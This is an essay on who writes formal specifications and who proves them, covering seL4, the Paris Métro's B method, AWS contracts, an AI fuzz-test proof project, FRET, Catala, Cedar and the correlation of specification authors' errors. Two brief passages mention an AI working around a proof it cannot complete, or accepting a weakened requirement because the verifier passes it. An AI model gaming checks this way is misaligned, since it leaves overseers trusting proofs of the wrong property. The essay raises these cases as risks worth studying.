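Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developers who add a requirement without deriving it directly from a higher-level one must report this "derived requirement" to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. *AI-Generated Code Risks*, published by Jama Software, which sells requirements-management software, points out that a model makes dozens of such decisions without stating them, for example about timeouts, retries and error handling. If an AI decides that a controller should wait two seconds for a sensor before giving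 up, it has in effect written a requirement, and under the aviation rule it would have to report that choice even if the proof succeeded.

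## How industrial verification teams divide specification from proof

Standards can require review of a specification, but they don't settle who drafts it or how far the people doing the proof may change it. Three projects had to answer these questions in practice before AI could write proofs: the seL4 operating-system kernel, the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, and a C library at Amazon Web Services (AWS). In all three, the people responsible for the proof also helped shape the specification. A 2026 project by Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, came much closer to separating the two roles, mainly because the property it proved was so general that there was little specification to write.

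### seL4 and its two teams

A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, the part that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe a machine-checked proof that a microkernel's C code meets its specification. They believe it was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research institute behind the project, show a team of kernel developers and a team of formal methods practitioners. The developers usually designed upwards from the hardware, and the practitioners downwards from a simple model. They compromised on a prototype in Haskell, a programming language that the kernel developers could work in and that a tool could translate into Isabelle, the project's proof assistant. The developers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C to make it fast.

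| Part | Who produced it | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Verification team | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype | Kernel developers | 5,700 lines | about 2 person-years |
| Executable specification | A translator, from the prototype | 13,000 lines of Isabelle | 3 person-months to set up |
| C implementation | Kernel developers | 8,700 lines | 2 person-months |
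| Proofs | Verification team | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | about 20 person-years |

Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries, and 11 into proofs about seL4 itself.

The abstract specification describes what each operation does, and the executable specification describes how. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which decides which thread (running task) gets the processor next, pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. Under the executable specification, it must search the queues from the highest priority to the lowest. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification but not the executable one.

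The proof has two steps, one from the abstract to the executable specification and one from there to the C code. For each step the team defined which states of the two levels correspond. They then proved that whenever the lower level moves to a new state, the upper level allows a move to a corresponding one. The abstract specification therefore permits everything the C code can do.

The first step of this process led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half concerned bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest only made the proof more convenient.

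During the second step, the team found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 that students and engineers had found by using the kernel. Most were slips. For example, one piece of code checked for zero to detect that no interrupt was waiting, but the chip's interrupt controller returns 0xFF in that case. The team made another 54 changes to the code only to make the proof easier.

This step also led to 78 changes to the specifications. Of those, 44 made the proof easier, and 34 exposed limits of the implementation that users needed to know about, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers. Swartout and Balzer predicted this second kind of change with their example of a stack that runs out of room.

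Klein and colleagues credit much of the verification team's productivity to its ability to rearrange the code in discussion with the designers. Late changes could still take a lot of work, though. One new feature altered less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke properties that many other proofs relied on.

If the argument for separation is right, seL4 divided the work in the wrong place. The team that had to finish the proof also wrote the abstract specification and could revise it, while separate developers wrote the kernel. This division gave some protection against mistakes in the specification, because the proof would fail if the specification misdescribed the code, but it gave none against omissions.

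The proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled kernel, which removed the assumption about the compiler.

### Line 14 and the B method

Paris Métro Line 14 opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport developed its safety-critical software with the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial devised. In B, the specification and the program are the first and last versions of the same model, written in closely related notations.

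Engineers start from requirements in ordinary language and write an abstract model with variables, an invariant that must always hold, and operations that change the variables. A model of train control might contain the set of occupied track sections, with an invariant that no two trains share a section. The engineers have to prove that every operation preserves the invariant.

They then refine the model in stages. The set of occupied sections might become an array with one true-or-false entry per section, plus a linking condition that an entry is true exactly when its section is in the set. Each stage generates its own proof obligations. The final version uses only instructions a computer can carry out directly, and a translator turns it into Ada.

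*Formal Methods in Industry* (Abrial, 2006) reports 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proof obligations for Matra's program. A tool proved about 92 per cent of these obligations automatically, and people proved the rest in 7.1 person-months. That is far less effort than the seL4 proof took, partly because Matra's engineers designed the program and its proof together.

The chain of proofs starts at the abstract model, so people had to judge whether that model matched the requirements. Matra had a validation team separate from its developers, as railway standards expect, and RATP, which operates the Métro, carried out its own assessment of the safety software. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) reports that no bugs were found in the proved software after the proof, either in testing or in the first months of service. This is encouraging evidence for both the abstract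 model and the code, because tests on a real line could have exposed a mistake in either. But the report comes from people who worked on the project, and the result can't show whether the proof or the human review contributed more.

### Developers who learned to write contracts at AWS

*Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) starts by criticizing the separation of proof teams from developers. Developers usually know why their code works and under what conditions, but they write little of this down, so a separate proof team has to reconstruct it, which is slow.

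The main example is AWS C Common, a library of basic data structures that Amazon's encryption software depends on. Unlike Cedar, Amazon's later language for access rules, it had no formal model to start from. One full-time verification engineer and two interns specified and verified 171 functions in nine modules over 24 weeks.

They used CBMC, a model checker for C that converts a program and its assertions into one large logical formula. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes an assertion fail. A solver either finds such an input or shows that none exists. CBMC unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and checks that this number is enough.

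Because the solver does the proving, the specialists spent most of their effort specifying what to prove. For each function, they wrote a harness averaging about 20 lines of C. A harness creates data with arbitrary contents, assumes the preconditions, calls the function and asserts the postconditions.

The verification team negotiated the preconditions with the developers. For each data structure, the team proposed the simplest condition it could and refined it until the developers accepted it and the existing tests passed. For a variable-length list, the first condition was only that the data pointer led to as many bytes as the list's recorded size. The final version had four parts, including one about lists of size zero that followed a long argument among the developers. Some thought the pointer's value was irrelevant in that case, and others insisted that it had to be null.

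Another part requires the total size of the items to fit in a machine integer. On a 32-bit machine, a list of 1,073,741,825 four-byte items needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the multiplication wraps around and gives 4. A program that used this result would reserve memory for only one item. The team found ten overflow problems that extensive testing had missed.

Because real callers may violate a precondition that is too strong, the team added the preconditions to the library as assertions that run with every test. Tests of another Amazon library that used AWS C Common then began to fail, and its developers confirmed that those tests had been calling the functions incorrectly. A proof that assumed the same preconditions would have succeeded without revealing these errors.

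The project found 83 problems, of which 57 involved null pointers and only two were of high severity. The verification team sent a patch and a proof with every report, and the developers accepted all of them. Two members of the verification team became the third and fifth most prolific contributors to the library. The developers, in turn, first asked for help with specifying new features and later wrote contracts themselves, adding 89 by August 2019.

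This worked partly because the contracts were in C, which the developers already read and wrote. However, some properties are awkward or impossible to express in C, and the proofs mainly cover memory safety and errors such as division by zero.

Specifications extracted from existing code can also inherit its bugs, as happened in Wang and colleagues' experiments with language models. Chong and colleagues relied on the developers to explain what they had intended the code to do. For example, in 13 cases CBMC reported an overflow that looked harmless, and the team suppressed the warning only after a developer confirmed that the overflow was deliberate.

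### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

The October 2026 project by Anthropic and Theorem also started from existing code, but nobody had to negotiate preconditions. It used fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of random or altered inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs them continuously on open-source software. A simple one for an imaginary document reader might look like this:

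```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  parse_document(data, size);
  return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer repeatedly calls this function with different bytes in `data`. A proof can cover every input below a certain size by showing that the compiled program always finishes normally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the size limit as 64 MB and lists the failures it rules out as crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. The project proved such statements for 239 entry points, which are functions like the one above, in 123 libraries.

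According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a tool converted the fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude then wrote the proofs. The proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, 900 times the length of the seL4 proofs, but they establish a much weaker property. The proofs for a program of 18,000 machine instructions take up some 600,000 lines.

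Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. If a bug could cause a crash under the conditions the statement covers, the statement was false until somebody fixed the code, so the proof applies to the repaired version.

AWS had tried a similar conversion and given it up. Its team began by replacing the fixed values in ordinary unit tests with arbitrary ones, but this was difficult because the fields of a data structure depend on one another. For example, a list's length can't exceed its capacity, and someone has to write down that constraint first. A fuzz test avoids the problem because its input can be any string of bytes, from which the library builds its own data structures.

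### Who wrote the property, and how little it covers

Several parties contributed to each statement. Whoever wrote the fuzz test, typically a maintainer of the library or a contributor to OSS-Fuzz, chose which functions to call, in what order and with what settings. Anthropic and Theorem chose the general requirement that the program exit normally, the size limit and the conversion method. They also had to supply a model of the machine, because a fuzz test doesn't contain one. Their model represents a processor based on the open RISC-V design and the parts of Linux that the program uses.

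The test authors had no stake in the proof. They wanted to find crashes, so a test that avoided the library's difficult code would have been of little use. This put them in a better position than the seL4 team, which had to prove its own specification. But they weren't trying to write a complete specification. For example, a document reader that ignored its input and reported success would satisfy the statement for the imaginary test above.

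Assertions in a fuzz test can make the resulting theorem much stronger. For example, a test could compress the input, decompress it and assert that the result matches the original. The strength of each guarantee therefore depends on what the test's author chose to assert, perhaps years earlier.

The guarantee also covers only the way the test uses the library, so it doesn't extend to an application that calls other functions, or the same ones in a different order. An AWS proof covers any caller that satisfies the function's preconditions. This is more useful to application developers, but someone has to work out those preconditions.

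OpenNET lists further risks outside the model, including problems with multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when the program starts) and malfunctioning hardware. The theorem about the RISC-V version also doesn't directly apply to the machine code that a compiler produces for x86 or Arm processors, which most servers and phones use.

The original seL4 proof stopped at C, so it relied on the compiler being correct. Proving properties of machine code removes that assumption but makes the description of the processor more important. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 produced the proof with frontier models and expert human guidance. Leip notes that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V,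 although far more deployed machines use it.

Two smaller parts of the Anthropic project used stronger specifications. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard, RFC 1950. People outside the project wrote the standard, but they wrote it in prose, so the proof depends on the translation into formal language.

The other was an interpreter, written in Rust, for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard implementation. The project also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases. These tests matter because a proof can only relate the interpreter to a written description of CPython, while the tests run CPython itself.

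### What the proof engineers contributed

The four projects divided the work as follows.

| Project | Specification | Program | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Verification team | Kernel developers | Verification team |
| Line 14 | Matra's engineers | Matra's engineers and a translator | Mostly a tool, with help from engineers |
| AWS C Common | Verification team and developers | Developers, with fixes from the verification team | A model checker |
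| Anthropic and Theorem | Authors of fuzz tests, Anthropic and Theorem | Library developers, with fixes from Claude | Claude |

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects people to specify the properties they want and leave the code and the proof to AI, without looking at the code. Kleppmann argues that writing a specification still takes expertise but is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. seL4's abstract specification took 4 person-months and its proofs took 20 person-years, which appears to support this.

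The comparison leaves out that the first proof step alone prompted about 300 changes to the abstract specification, so the version the team finally proved was partly a product of the proof. If the owner locks a first draft and sends it to an AI, somebody or something else has to find the problems that prompted such changes.

An AI proof engineer can find bugs in code, as Claude's hundreds of fixes show. Tolmach and Klaus describe another case, in which Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write formal models of an Anthropic software library. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus think formalisation works well for finding bugs because it makes people and models state their assumptions, but they add that such a run doesn't show the code is correct.

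Faults in a specification are a harder test, and some of them block the proof. If the seL4 specification had promised unlimited identifiers, no proof about the C code could have succeeded. An AI would have had to report the conflict or find a way around it, as the model in the reinforcement-learning study did. An AI that returns only a proof or a failure also leaves out the most useful part of a human engineer's answer, which is what condition is wrong and what input shows it.

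Other faults don't block the proof. AWS's team could probably have completed its proofs under either convention for empty lists, but it asked the developers which they meant, and the developers discovered that they disagreed. A proof engineer who works on a specification for months also has time to notice that it omits something important. None of these projects measured how often that happened. The Anthropic project provides little evidence about whether an AI would do the same, because its main statements all came from one template and gave Claude little to question.

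Replacing the human proof engineer with an AI also makes it easier for a specification's owner to refuse changes requested to simplify the proof, and to let the AI try the harder version. In seL4, about 250 specification changes in the first step and 44 in the second were made to simplify the proof. Many may have been harmless, and some probably made the design simpler, but they also reduced the work of the people who requested them.

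*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a person guides one AI agent in writing Lean specifications, and separate agents search for proofs. Lean's kernel checks every proof against the approved specification. Chaudhuri and colleagues used the system to prove several security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app, including that a stolen key does not expose earlier messages.

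The proofs came to about 6.5 million lines, which nobody needs to read. But people do have to trust the specifications and definitions of the processor's behaviour that the proofs depend on, which come to about 26,000 lines. These are more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification, and whoever approves them won't have spent years proving things about them.

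## Specification languages for domain experts

Approving 26,000 lines of Lean requires someone who can read Lean. A tax lawyer or a bank's security administrator knows the rules a program must follow, but rarely knows Lean or Dafny. If they sign off on a formal specification they can't read, they own it in name only.

Even people with some training read formal specifications badly. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, whether sets of formulas would keep a player safe in a simulated game of capture-the-flag and let it finish its task. The participants leaned towards approval, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on the invalid ones that a reviewer most needs to catch. Writing them is also difficult. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, and found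 that people made the most errors when translating English into formulas.

One response is a controlled natural language, a restricted subset of an ordinary language with a fixed grammar and in some cases a formal meaning. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2015) adds that it must be deliberately designed and still largely understandable to speakers of the ordinary language. EARS and FRETish, described next, fit this definition. Catala and Cedar are formal languages whose designers tried to make them readable to lawyers and administrators.

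### Sentence templates in EARS

Alistair Mavin and colleagues published the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) in 2009. It has five sentence templates, shown here with requirements for a bank like Farchi's.

| Template | Example |
|---|---|
| Always true | The bank shall record every transfer. |
| Event | **When** a customer requests a transfer, the bank shall check the balance. |
| State | **While** an account is frozen, the bank shall refuse transfers from it. |
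| Optional feature | **Where** an account has an overdraft, the bank shall include it in the available balance. |
| Unwanted situation | **If** the balance is too low, **then** the bank shall refuse the transfer. |

In an early aviation case study, EARS made requirements easier to understand and less ambiguous, according to *On Systematically Building a Controlled Natural Language for Functional Requirements* (2020). *Knowledge-Assisted Reasoning of Model-Augmented System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2021) attributes much of the benefit to the discussions that the keywords provoke. Engineers often omit critical requirements because they make naive assumptions about failures, and a template reserved for unwanted situations prompts them to ask what could go wrong. Such a template is a useful addition to separate authorship, which does little to prevent omissions.

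But EARS does not give its sentences a full formal meaning. The last sentence in the table leaves open whether the bank may also refuse a transfer when the balance is high enough. If it may, a bank that refuses every transfer meets the requirement. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021) surveyed 104 people who work with requirements about 12 conditional sentences. They disagreed about whether the condition was only sufficient for the result or also necessary, even when they knew how the system behaved.

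Some tools also analyse requirements written in the templates. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026) lists one, EARS-CTRL, for controller requirements. Without such a tool, somebody has to translate each sentence before a proof engineer can use it, and that person decides whatever the sentence left open.

### One FRET sentence and its formula

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) automatically translates requirements written in FRETish, a controlled language, into temporal logic. Each FRETish sentence must contain a component, the word "shall" and a response. Optional fields state the mode in which the requirement applies, the condition that triggers it and the timing of the response. FRET also explains each requirement in words, draws a diagram of it and lets the user try it out in a simulator.

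Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used FRET on 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. One said that the robot should take corrective action "in a timely manner" when such action is required. In FRETish it became:

```
Upon corrective_action_required Robot shall
within 30 seconds satisfy corrective_action_applied
```

With *c* for "corrective action required" and *a* for "corrective action applied", FRET produces this formula:

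```
G((!c & X c) -> X F[0,30] a)  &  (c -> F[0,30] a)
```

The formula treats time as a series of steps. `G` means "at every step", `X` means "at the next step", and `F[0,30]` means "at some point from now until 30 steps later". The symbols `!`, `&` and `->` stand for "not", "and" and "implies". The first half requires *a* to be true at some point within 30 steps whenever *c* changes from false to true. The second half covers the case where *c* is already true at the start. Thirty steps equal thirty seconds only if the system takes one step per second.

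The template required the author to replace "timely" with a number. It also required a choice that the original sentence left implicit, between a duty that arises once, when the need begins, and one that continues for as long as the need lasts. In FRETish, "upon" means the duty arises once, while "whenever" means it arises at every step where the condition holds. Suppose a sleeve snags at second 10 and stays snagged until second 100, and the robot makes one unsuccessful attempt to free it at second 20.

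| Word | Core of the formula | Does the robot comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Upon | `(!c & X c) -> X F[0,30] a` | Yes, because it acted within 30 seconds of the snag |
| Whenever | `c -> F[0,30] a` | No, because at second 21 the sleeve was still snagged and no action followed by second 51 |

FRET's own developers have got this distinction wrong. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) formalised a requirement for an autopilot mode that holds an aircraft's roll angle. If the aircraft is banked by more than 30 degrees when the pilot engages the mode, the autopilot should hold 30 degrees in the same direction. The team's first version began with "if", which FRETish treats like "upon". In the simulator, they saw that the requirement applied only at the first step where the condition held, which was not what they meant. They rewrote it to apply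 at every such step, then rewrote it again to apply at the moment the autopilot enters the mode.

A verifier then found that the engineers' model of the autopilot violated this third version. With the aircraft at −90 degrees, the model set the target to 0 instead of −30, because it used the angle from one step earlier. The team tried a fourth version that required the target to equal the earlier angle, and the verifier accepted it. After inspecting the model, though, they thought it was probably incomplete or faulty, and did not conclude that the requirement had been wrong. An AI with authority over the requirement, whose only goal was the verifier's acceptance, could have stopped at the fourth version.

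### What FRET has found, and what it cannot express

Mavridou and colleagues captured 69 of 74 requirements that Lockheed Martin had published as a challenge for verification tools. Two of the other five were so unclear that even the domain expert could not help interpret them. They also found two rules that conflicted. One moved an autopilot from its transition state to standby when the pilot was in control, and the other moved it from transition to normal operation when the system was supported and the sensor data were good. No program can obey both rules if all of those conditions hold at once.

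FRET can now look for such conflicts before anyone writes a program. In the dressing robot's requirements, it found that one rule made the robot confirm a command immediately when there was ambiguity or risk, while two others required the robot to use several channels of communication, such as speech and gesture, before confirming. The check also showed that the requirements did not specify the robot's initial state fully enough.

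Stating a requirement as a number can also reveal that it is weak. The robot was required to detect possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy", which the team formalised as a probability of at least 0.9. A robot that misses one possible collision in ten therefore passes, which a reader of the original phrase might not have expected.

Engineers outside NASA have reacted well to FRET. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with Collins Aerospace in which 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller grew to 42 through discussion and a study of the test cases. According to *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), the company's engineers called the FRETish versions "much more clear" than the originals. Mavridou's *Let's speak FRETish* lists other users, including the nuclear research centre CERN, which applies FRET to industrial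 control systems. This evidence consists of users' opinions and individual findings, and none of the projects compared FRET with another way of spending the same hours on the requirements.

Domain experts have also had a lot of help. For the dressing robot, two researchers wrote the sentences over ten weeks, and a domain expert spent about ten hours explaining unclear requirements. That expert and a FRET expert then checked every sentence. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues say in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* that developers on a NASA mission needed help at first with the finer points of meaning, but soon worked effectively because their requirements followed a few patterns.

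A sentence can still read naturally but mean something its author didn't intend. If the author leaves out the timing, FRET assumes "eventually". One of the engine requirements is that under sensor faults, while tracking the pilot's commands, the controller shall satisfy its control objectives. With FRET's default, a controller could neglect those objectives for an hour, meet them once, and still comply. In the four projects that Farrell and colleagues describe, 66 of 211 sentences either contained "eventually" or gave no timing.

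FRETish also cannot express some things directly. It had no way to say "for every sensor", so Farrell and colleagues imitated it with a naming convention. Mavridou and colleagues could not refer directly to a variable's previous value, or to a condition that had lasted ten seconds. Translation into FRETish sometimes loses part of a requirement's meaning. Two of the robot's requirements, to listen for the user's speech while playing audio and to stop the audio when the user speaks, became the same sentence. That sentence requires the audio to stop once the robot has detected speech, so a robot that never listens can satisfy it.

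### The translator joins the trusted base

If FRET produced the wrong formula, a proof engineer could prove the wrong property without anyone noticing. *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) reduces this risk by defining FRETish mathematically and proving, in the PVS proof assistant, that FRET's translation method agrees with the definition. Proving all 160 combinations of mode, condition and timing one by one would have taken too long, so the proof combines results about each field.

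The work exposed two mistakes in the published description of the translation, although the program was right in both places. The proof covers formulas that look back over a finite run of the system. Conrad and colleagues left formulas that look forward, like the one for the dressing robot, for later.

Such a proof also cannot show that the definition matches what an English speaker takes the sentence to mean. In their example, an aircraft in flight mode must raise an alert within three seconds of coming too close to another. Under the definition, no alert is due if flight mode ends two seconds after the aircraft come too close. The translation preserves that rule, but a pilot reading the sentence would probably not guess it.

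### Statutes and code side by side in Catala

Tax and benefit offices face the same difficulty with laws. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a practice in which an agency's lawyers write a detailed explanation of the statute for the programmers. The explanation is often ambiguous, so the programmers spend hours on the phone asking what it means.

Catala is a programming language that puts the code for each provision next to its legal text. A lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together, so the lawyer can object while the programmer is still writing. Catala code is structured like a statute, with a general rule followed by its exceptions. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain couples who file jointly.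 Catala keeps the code for each rule beside its own paragraph and marks the second as an exception to the first, whereas an ordinary program would combine the two in one conditional. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict instead of silently picking one.

While translating the rules for French family benefits into Catala, Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official implementation. That is a good result for the method, though one bug is little basis for estimating how many others it would find. The evidence on readability comes from a study of 18 law students on one master's course. Catala's designers expect lawyers to write specifications together with someone who knows the language.

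Because the statute is in prose, developers can only test the finished code, often against other software. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) surveys earlier work and finds that such code is usually tested against the administration's own program, a tax calculator or a single official outcome. The paper instead compares executable rules for the status of small and medium-sized Korean firms with independent records of real outcomes. A misreading of the statute shared by two programs cannot distort these records.

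### Access rules in Cedar

Amazon's language Cedar has the narrower purpose of deciding who may do what to which resource. This narrower scope allows much stronger automatic checks. The following policy lets customers transfer money out of their own accounts unless those accounts are frozen.

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
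when { resource.frozen };
```

The `principal` is the person making the request, and the `resource` is the account the money leaves. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does, and refuses all others. Forgetting a `permit` therefore blocks someone who should have access, which users will report. Forgetting a `forbid` is more dangerous because the mistake may go unreported.

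Suppose an administrator tidies the policy into a single rule:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal && !resource.frozen };
```

The administrator can ask whether the two versions allow exactly the same requests. Cedar's analyser turns each version into a logical formula and has a solver search for a request that one allows and the other refuses. Here there is none, so the versions are equivalent. Now suppose the bank adds the same new rule to both, permitting branch managers to make transfers from any account. The analyser finds a difference:

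| Request | Two original rules plus the new one | Tidied rule plus the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, another person's active account | Allowed | Allowed |
| Manager, another person's frozen account | Refused | Allowed |

The separate `forbid` overrides the new permission, but the condition inside the tidied rule restricts only that rule. An administrator can judge the request in the last row without knowing how the solver works or reading the policies closely.

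The solver can always answer such questions correctly because Cedar's designers restricted what policies can express. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduces the language, also relies on a validator that compares each policy with a description of the data. This check matters because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. If an account's record had no `frozen` field, the `forbid` in the original policy would cause an error and the transfer would go through, but the tidied version would refuse it.

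The restriction also means that most of a bank's specification can't be written in Cedar. Cedar evaluates policies one request at a time, so a policy can't require transfers to conserve the total amount of money. The analyser compares a policy only with another formal policy, so it can't check whether the bank wanted managers to have the new permission.

### Policies that a model translates

Since 2025, several systems have used a language model to write formal rules from existing documents. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns written instructions for an AI agent into Cedar policies that limit the agent's actions. An ordinary program rejects policies with syntax errors, contradictions or rules that have no effect, but checking that the policies mean the same as the instructions relies on a second language model's judgment.

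A policy can pass a mechanical check and still make wrong decisions. *Reparo* (2026) had models write access policies from the contents of software repositories, and between 99 and 100 per cent of the results were valid after repair. It then compared the policies' decisions with expected decisions that models had generated separately. They agreed at least 98.2 per cent of the time for OpenFGA, a language for permissions based on relationships, but 82.0 to 86.5 per cent for Cedar and 76.3 to 80.2 per cent for Rego, a more general policy language. These figures don't give error rates, because either side could be wrong when they disagree, but they do show that validity is a poor guide to meaning. The same caution applies to an experiment in law cited by *Closing the Loop* (2026), in which the older model GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8 per cent of the code was syntactically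 valid.

Other designs leave fewer decisions to the language model. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the model fills in a small fixed template, and a compiler without AI builds the policy from it. The compiler is as predictable as FRET, but the template's contents still depend on the model. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) goes further by limiting the model to supplying inputs for a handwritten Catala encoding of part of Dutch insolvency law, for example by judging whether the facts of a case fit an open-ended legal concept.

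*AutoCedar* (2026) comes closest to separating the specification from the implementation. It uses material that has already passed review to calculate which requests the policy should allow, and fixes that target before the model writes anything. Cedar's analyser then compares the model's policy with the target and returns any request on which they differ. As with a locked Lean theorem, errors that the review misses can carry over into the result.

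### Who owns rules that the expert reads only in prose

Amazon sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the underlying method, in which a model turns a policy document into structured rules, each written both as a formal expression and in ordinary language. Suppose a bank's compliance officer reads and approves only the ordinary-language version: "Managers may make transfers from any account that is not frozen." If the formal rule behaves like the tidied Cedar policy, managers can empty frozen accounts, even though the sentence the officer approved doesn't allow it.

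The officer owns the policy document, but the specification is the formal rule, and its author in practice is the model, together with whoever chose the model and can change its output. Requiring the officer's approval doesn't change this, because if the officer approves a rule without understanding it, the translator has still made the decision. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that if the formal policy lacks a condition, enforcing it cannot recover what the author intended. It therefore checks that at least one formal rule represents each relevant requirement in the document. This check would catch an omitted requirement but not a mistranslated one.

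Having a model translate the rules back into prose helps less than it seems to. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain access policies fluently but cannot reason reliably about exactly what the policies allow, even when working from their own explanations. Their tool first mechanically computes a precise description of the allowed requests. A language model then simplifies that description. The tool measures how closely the simpler version matches the policy and discards it if the match is too poor. In a user study, this approach raised participants' accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39 to 93 per cent.

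An expert can also judge specific requests. The compliance officer may not be able to read Cedar, but can say at once whether a manager should be able to take money from a frozen account. If the model must change the rule to fit that answer, the officer has decided what the policy does in that case. The policy still follows the model's interpretation in every case the officer isn't shown.

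## How independent two specification authors really are

An expert who can judge only a few requests needs a way to find the ones that matter, and comparing two separately written specifications can help. If only one of them lets managers take money from frozen accounts, the comparison brings up that request and the compliance officer can decide whether it should be allowed. If both authors overlook frozen accounts, the comparison won't reveal the mistake, and the officer won't be asked about it. The value of a second author therefore depends on how often the two make the same mistake.

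### Separate authors, separate information and independent errors

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that writers on this subject use the word "independent" loosely. It can refer to who wrote the specifications, what their authors knew, or how the authors' errors are distributed.

Separate authorship means that different people or systems wrote the two specifications. Some experiments have lacked even that, including one from the 1980s in which the same person wrote all the specifications, though in three different languages.

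Two specification authors who never meet can still share information. They may read the same ambiguous request or learn from the same textbook. If one of them reports a mistake in the request, the project manager may send a correction to both. Two language models probably share a great deal of training data, even if separate organisations run them.

Two authors' errors are statistically independent if learning that one got a condition wrong doesn't change the probability that the other did. Neither separate authorship nor a ban on communication guarantees this.

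### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose each author gets a given condition wrong with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the authors always err together. The probability that both err is then:

P(both err) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

This follows from the definition of correlation. If each author errs with probability *p*, independent errors coincide with probability *p*². That probability can rise by at most *p*(1 − *p*), to *p*, which happens when neither author ever errs alone. The correlation is the fraction of this maximum increase that occurs.

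| Correlation | Both err, if each errs 10% of the time | Both err, if each errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If two authors' errors have a correlation of 0.3 and each author errs 10 per cent of the time, they err together nearly four times as often as independent authors would. Assuming independence is more misleading for better authors, because the ratio rises to about 31 when each errs 1 per cent of the time.

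These figures are upper limits on what a comparison misses, because it misses only matching errors. Suppose one author forgets to require enough money in the account for a transfer, and the other requires the balance to exceed the transfer amount, though an equal balance is enough. Both specifications are wrong, but they differ, so comparing them reveals a problem.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, also distinguish identical wrong results from different ones. They count both as failures because they have in mind a critical system that is already running and cannot safely stop. But when two specification authors disagree before anybody writes the program, the disagreement only delays the work.

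Eckhardt and Lee doubt that a single correlation can fully describe the problem, because some inputs are much more likely than others to cause shared errors. They model that variation and use it to explain why working separately doesn't by itself make errors independent.

Suppose a fifth of the conditions in a request are hard. Each author gets a hard condition wrong half the time and never errs on the rest, so each errs on 10 per cent of conditions overall. The authors err independently on any one hard condition, so both get it wrong a quarter of the time. Both are therefore wrong on 5 per cent of all conditions, whereas multiplying their overall error rates would predict 1 per cent. The correlation between their errors is about 0.44, although neither author influenced the other.

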